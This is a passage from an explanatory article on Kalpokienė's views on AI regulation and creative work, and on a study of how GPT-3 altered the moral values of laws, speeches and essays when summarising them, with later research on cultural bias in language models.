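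Readers would also learn less from the Act than they might expect, because the machine-readable mark is invisible to them. Publishers have to disclose deepfakes and generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but not a generated romance novel. A designation would give readers information that the Act does not, so Kalpokienė's proposal still has a purpose now that the EU has legislated. In a resolution on copyright and generative AI, the European Parliament has since called for AI-generated content to be marked. The Leiden Law Blog post describes this approach as more pessimistic about human creators than the voluntary labels are. Authors who label their own work as human expect its value to rise.

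### Jobs, skills and the timing of regulation

In the 2023 interview Kalpokienė said that society might one day decide it no longer needs human creative abilities and leave creative work to AI, but that it should debate the question first. She said that regulation could preserve certain skills, and that society might see value in employing human creators even if doing so was not very competitive. This argument is a stronger basis for her proposals than the economic argument for incentives, because it does not depend on human work being better or on buyers noticing the difference. However, it requires voters to accept higher costs to preserve skills they may not use themselves.

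Alkas.lt introduced the interview with a Goldman Sachs report from that year, saying that as many as 300 million people in the EU and the United States might lose their jobs to automation. The bank's economists had estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, which is a weaker claim because someone whose job is partly automated may keep it. Kalpokienė predicted that AI would change the skills employers want without driving people out of work altogether, which was closer to the report than the introduction was.

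Her example of a new skill, writing instructions for AI tools, has aged less well. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialist job of writing them was already obsolete, partly because the software had become better at interpreting what users meant. Her more general advice, to learn how AI works, does not depend on any one occupation. The EU included a version of it in Article 4 of the AI Act, which from February 2025 required companies that supply or use AI to make sure their staff understood the technology well enough.

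The Act's history also supports her warning that both hasty and late regulation can do harm. The Commission published its draft in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, and based it mainly on the purposes for which people would use AI. A chatbot that can write a contract, a poem or a medical summary has no single purpose, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. When those rules began to apply in August 2025, illustrators and translators had been reporting lost work for more than a year, and the Act was not designed to replace their income.

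## The study of cultural values in GPT-3

People use language models to summarise, translate and edit existing texts, and a model can change the meaning in the process. In 2021 Kalpokienė and six other researchers tested whether GPT-3 preserved a text's moral position when summarising it. They used laws, speeches and philosophical writing from several countries.

Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, reported that the values often changed and that the new ones tended to match majority opinion in the United States. The "accent" is a moral outlook that favours individual rights and self-reliance. On 23 March 2026, the journal *AI and Ethics* published a heavily rewritten version by Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*.

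Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney led the project. According to the contribution statement in the 2026 article, all seven authors did the original research, Johnson wrote the new version, and Kalpokienė was one of five co-authors who reviewed it and suggested changes. Neither paper lists who handled which text. The researchers chose material from countries and languages they knew, and the fluent speakers among them translated it. Kalpokienė was the only one at a Lithuanian university, so she probably supplied the Lithuanian speech, and her legal training would have been useful for the laws and official documents.

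The preprint has had far more readers than most exploratory studies. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Johnson counts more than 240 citations of it by March 2026.

### Why training data might change a summary

GPT-3 produces text by using its training data to calculate which words are likely to come next. More than 93% of that data was in English, which is the first language of about 5% of the world's people. French came second with 1.8%. The group hypothesised that the mainstream values of the culture that dominates a model's training data will influence what it writes. For example, if most of the English text about gun licensing includes warnings about lost freedom, the model may add one even when summarising a law written to protect the public.

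The 93% figure measures only language, and Australians, Indians and Britons also write in English. The group inferred the American majority from the kinds of website in the data. Still, the hypothesis raises the question of whose values count as human ones, which people debating human-centred law tend to skip.

### How the group tested GPT-3

The 2022 paper lists twelve texts from eight countries and two international bodies. They include an Australian firearms law, a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*, Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees, a Spanish minister's speech for Pride, the Philippine constitution's section on marriage and a Colombian Indigenous manifesto. The researchers looked for texts with a clear moral position, often one that most Americans would not share. They tested texts in English, French, German, Spanish and Lithuanian, along with English translations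 of the non-English ones.

The researchers used two templates that OpenAI supplied. One added "tl;dr" to the end of the text, short for "too long; didn't read", which internet users write before a short summary. The other asked for an explanation suitable for a second grader, a child of about seven. Because the software picks its words partly at random, the same request gives different answers, so they repeated each test. The 2022 paper reports three to five runs per test, and the 2026 article reports six for an English text and ten to twelve for one in another language.

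The whole group then read the outputs together and discussed which values they contained. When an output departed from its source, the group compared it with opinion polls, mainly the World Values Survey, in which researchers interview people in about 120 countries about religion, family, politics and similar subjects.

### From a firearms law to a campaign message

Australia tightened its gun laws in 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. The extract the group used calls gun ownership "a privilege that is conditional on the overriding need to ensure public safety". It also bans most automatic and self-loading weapons and requires licence holders to show a genuine reason for having a gun.

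One of GPT-3's summaries began with a fairly accurate account of the ban and the real reason for it. This was followed by a prediction that all firearms would be confiscated, bringing "the end of the right to self-defense", and a call for Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill, although the law had already been in force for 25 years. In 2022 the group had printed this output with "[guns]" in place of the list of banned weapons, which made it look less accurate than it was.

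The survey figures fit the group's interpretation only loosely. When asked to choose between freedom and security, 69.5% of Americans chose freedom, but so did 51.2% of Australians. In a 2019 poll, 47% of Americans said that protecting gun rights mattered more than controlling gun ownership, with 81% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats holding this view. The summary therefore seems closer to one side of an American debate than to the views of the country as a whole.

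It was also unusual. Of the six summaries of the firearms law, four kept the original value reasonably well, and another blamed the Greens, an Australian political party. The other texts from individual countries for which the 2026 article gives counts did worse:

| Text | Outputs | Outputs that kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 |
| De Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
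| Merkel's speech on refugees | 20 | 6 |
| French report on secularism | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | 8 | 7 |

The article divides the 20 Merkel outputs into 6 faithful, 10 altered and 5 nonsensical or irrelevant ones, which add up to 21. Even allowing for this error, only about 30% of the outputs for the four national texts kept the original value, which is poor for a tool meant to summarise.

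### Were the new values American?

De Beauvoir's passage mocks the man who wants a woman to resist him just enough to make her surrender flattering. GPT-3 turned it into dating advice, in which women find nice men boring and prefer dangerous ones. This is the group's most convincing example, because the "nice guy" who loses out to a "bad boy" is a stock figure of American popular culture.

Other cases are harder to call American. GPT-3 turned Merkel's appeal to help refugees into a list of reasons for limiting immigration, which Johnson and colleagues connect with the rhetoric of the first Trump administration. But Germans were also calling for limits at the time. In January 2016 Horst Seehofer, whose party governed in coalition with Merkel's, called for a limit of 200,000 refugees a year. The French report presents secularism as a source of national unity and a guarantee of individual freedom.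 One output described France as undemocratic for restricting religious symbols, as an American critic might, but another described Muslims as a threat to France, as the French far right had for decades.

The Lithuanian test mostly showed that GPT-3 was poor at Lithuanian. President Gitanas Nausėda's 2021 speech commemorated the hundreds of thousands of people punished by the Soviet regime, many of whom were deported. In one output, garbled Lithuanian text described deportation as having been, until now, a legal right of the Lithuanian people. This grossly distorts the speech, but it does not reflect a view held by most Americans.

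GPT-3 also distorted an American text, "The Ballot or the Bullet", in which Malcolm X told Black Americans in 1964 that politicians took their votes and gave them nothing in return. The outputs repeated that the Democrats were the party of slavery and the Ku Klux Klan. Johnson and colleagues said in 2022 that the shift was often smaller for American authors, but gave no figures.

GPT-3 did preserve the values in some texts. Its summary of a speech by Tarana Burke, founder of the #MeToo movement, kept the message about sexual violence. It mostly repeated the Colombian manifesto word for word, which preserved the manifesto's values but did not show that GPT-3 could summarise them. The best results came from a UNESCO text on AI and the environment, and in 2026 the group also counted the UN convention on discrimination against women as a success.

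Johnson and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may be less likely to distort texts negotiated by many countries, either because these texts combine several cultures' values or because their drafters choose neutral language. Two documents are not enough to establish this. UN prose is also repetitive and common on the internet, so GPT-3 may have been trained on more of it. The group also judged these outputs generously. One summary of the UNESCO text says only that AI has a bright future but also challenges, omitting the original's duty to reduce environmental damage.

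### Weaknesses of the method

The choice of texts makes it likely that the summaries will appear to shift towards American values. If researchers pick texts that most Americans would disagree with, almost any summary that loses the original position will look more American than the source. A fairer test would include texts that conflict with majority opinion in other countries, such as France or Japan, and count how often the summaries moved towards French or Japanese views. It would also include American texts in favour of gun rights, to see whether GPT-3 preserved their position.

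The results also depended on how the readers, who knew the hypothesis, interpreted the outputs. In one French output, GPT-3 copied de Beauvoir's passage and added that the text was a call to rape. In 2022 the group recorded the value in this output as a belief that sexually liberated women are promiscuous. In 2026 they described it as an accusation against de Beauvoir, which is much closer to the output's wording. The group also reported in 2022 that summaries of the UN convention leaned towards "pro-life" views, but none of the eight outputs in the 2026 article opposes abortion, and one calls it a human right. The article does not explain this reversal, although the group had gone back to the raw data before rewriting the paper.

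The English translation printed in 2022 also omitted the word "not" from a statement by Merkel, who had said that most Germans fortunately did not know the exhaustion and fear of fleeing for their lives. The 2026 article has the wrong translation in one table and the correct one in another.

Nobody can repeat the experiment to settle these doubts, because OpenAI kept updating GPT-3 during the months of testing without documenting the changes, and the 2021 version no longer exists. Unlike a current chatbot, GPT-3 came from a time when OpenAI had barely begun training its models to follow instructions. When given a request for a summary, it simply continued the text, and on internet forums the text after "tl;dr" is often an angry opinion.

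The group anticipated the complaint that they had picked the worst examples. They compare their work to beachcombing, in which a collector keeps the interesting things the tide brings in, and argue that one distorted summary in six matters when millions of people use the software. This is right as an argument about harm, because a citizen who reads the one bad summary of a law is not helped by the good ones five other people got. But showing which culture's values a model favours requires systematic counts, not a collection of striking examples.

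### Pluralist evaluation

The 2026 article makes more modest claims about what GPT-3's outputs reveal. Johnson and colleagues now treat GPT-3 as a historical baseline and say its outputs show tendencies produced by the training data, not values the model holds. They also write more about how to test such systems.

They start from moral value pluralism, the view that several values are legitimate, that these can conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. Unlike a relativist, a pluralist can still say that some values are more coherent than others, or suit a situation better. Most tests of language models have an answer key, and whoever writes the key decides which values are correct. For instance, a test for offensive language may penalise speech that is polite where the speaker lives but rude by American standards.

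A pluralist evaluation describes the values in a model's outputs and compares them with those of different populations. For the firearms law, a full version would report how many summaries put public safety first and how many put self-defence first, alongside survey results from Australia, the United States and other countries. Johnson developed this idea further in her thesis, without the co-authors, during an internship at Google. Her World Values Benchmark tests a model with several wordings of each survey question, because small changes in phrasing altered the answers, and compares the spread of answers with the spread in each country. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, the answers of the model she tested were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands, which suggests that a model trained on English does not reflect American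 values on every subject.

Describing the values in a model's output is not enough to tell a developer what to change. This hardly matters for summaries, because a summary of an Australian law should contain the law's values whatever anyone thinks of them. It becomes a problem when someone asks a chatbot whether to divorce or how to treat an elderly parent, because there is no source text to follow.

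The group's advice has shifted since 2022, when they hoped for models that would respect basic rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and also cope with conflicts between value systems. In 2026 they warned that treating human-rights language as universal may export one culture's ethics, but also recommended UN and UNESCO documents as reference points for training and testing. The warning and the recommendation are compatible only if developers use those documents to detect changes and not as the standard every answer must meet.

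### Values in newer models

Later researchers have mostly asked models to answer the surveys rather than write summaries. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Models from Chinese companies show the same tendency. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires about moral values to ten American and ten Chinese models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, reduced the gap only slightly.

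This supports the GPT-3 group's description of a Western lean more than their explanation for it. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also finds a Western lean in newer models. But it reports that AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, did not move towards Arab values, and that three Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text still gave Western-looking answers. It attributes the pattern less to training data than to the usual test of ten survey questions in English. Haslett and colleagues used 55 questions and also asked them in Chinese, so the short English test cannot be the whole explanation, and it remains unclear why the lean persists.

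Answering a survey also differs from summarising a text, so a model that gives American answers about divorce might still summarise the Philippine constitution correctly. The closest recent parallel to the 2021 test is *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which used 86 essays that people had written and revised after expert comments. When language models revised the same drafts in response to the comments, their versions differed from the drafts much more than the writers' own revisions did. This shows that newer models can still change what an author meant, although the comparison does not measure national values.

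In *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025), readers judged that summaries preserved a news article's moral framing better when researchers had told the models to identify the article's morally loaded words and keep them. In 2021, users could not rely on GPT-3 to follow such an instruction.
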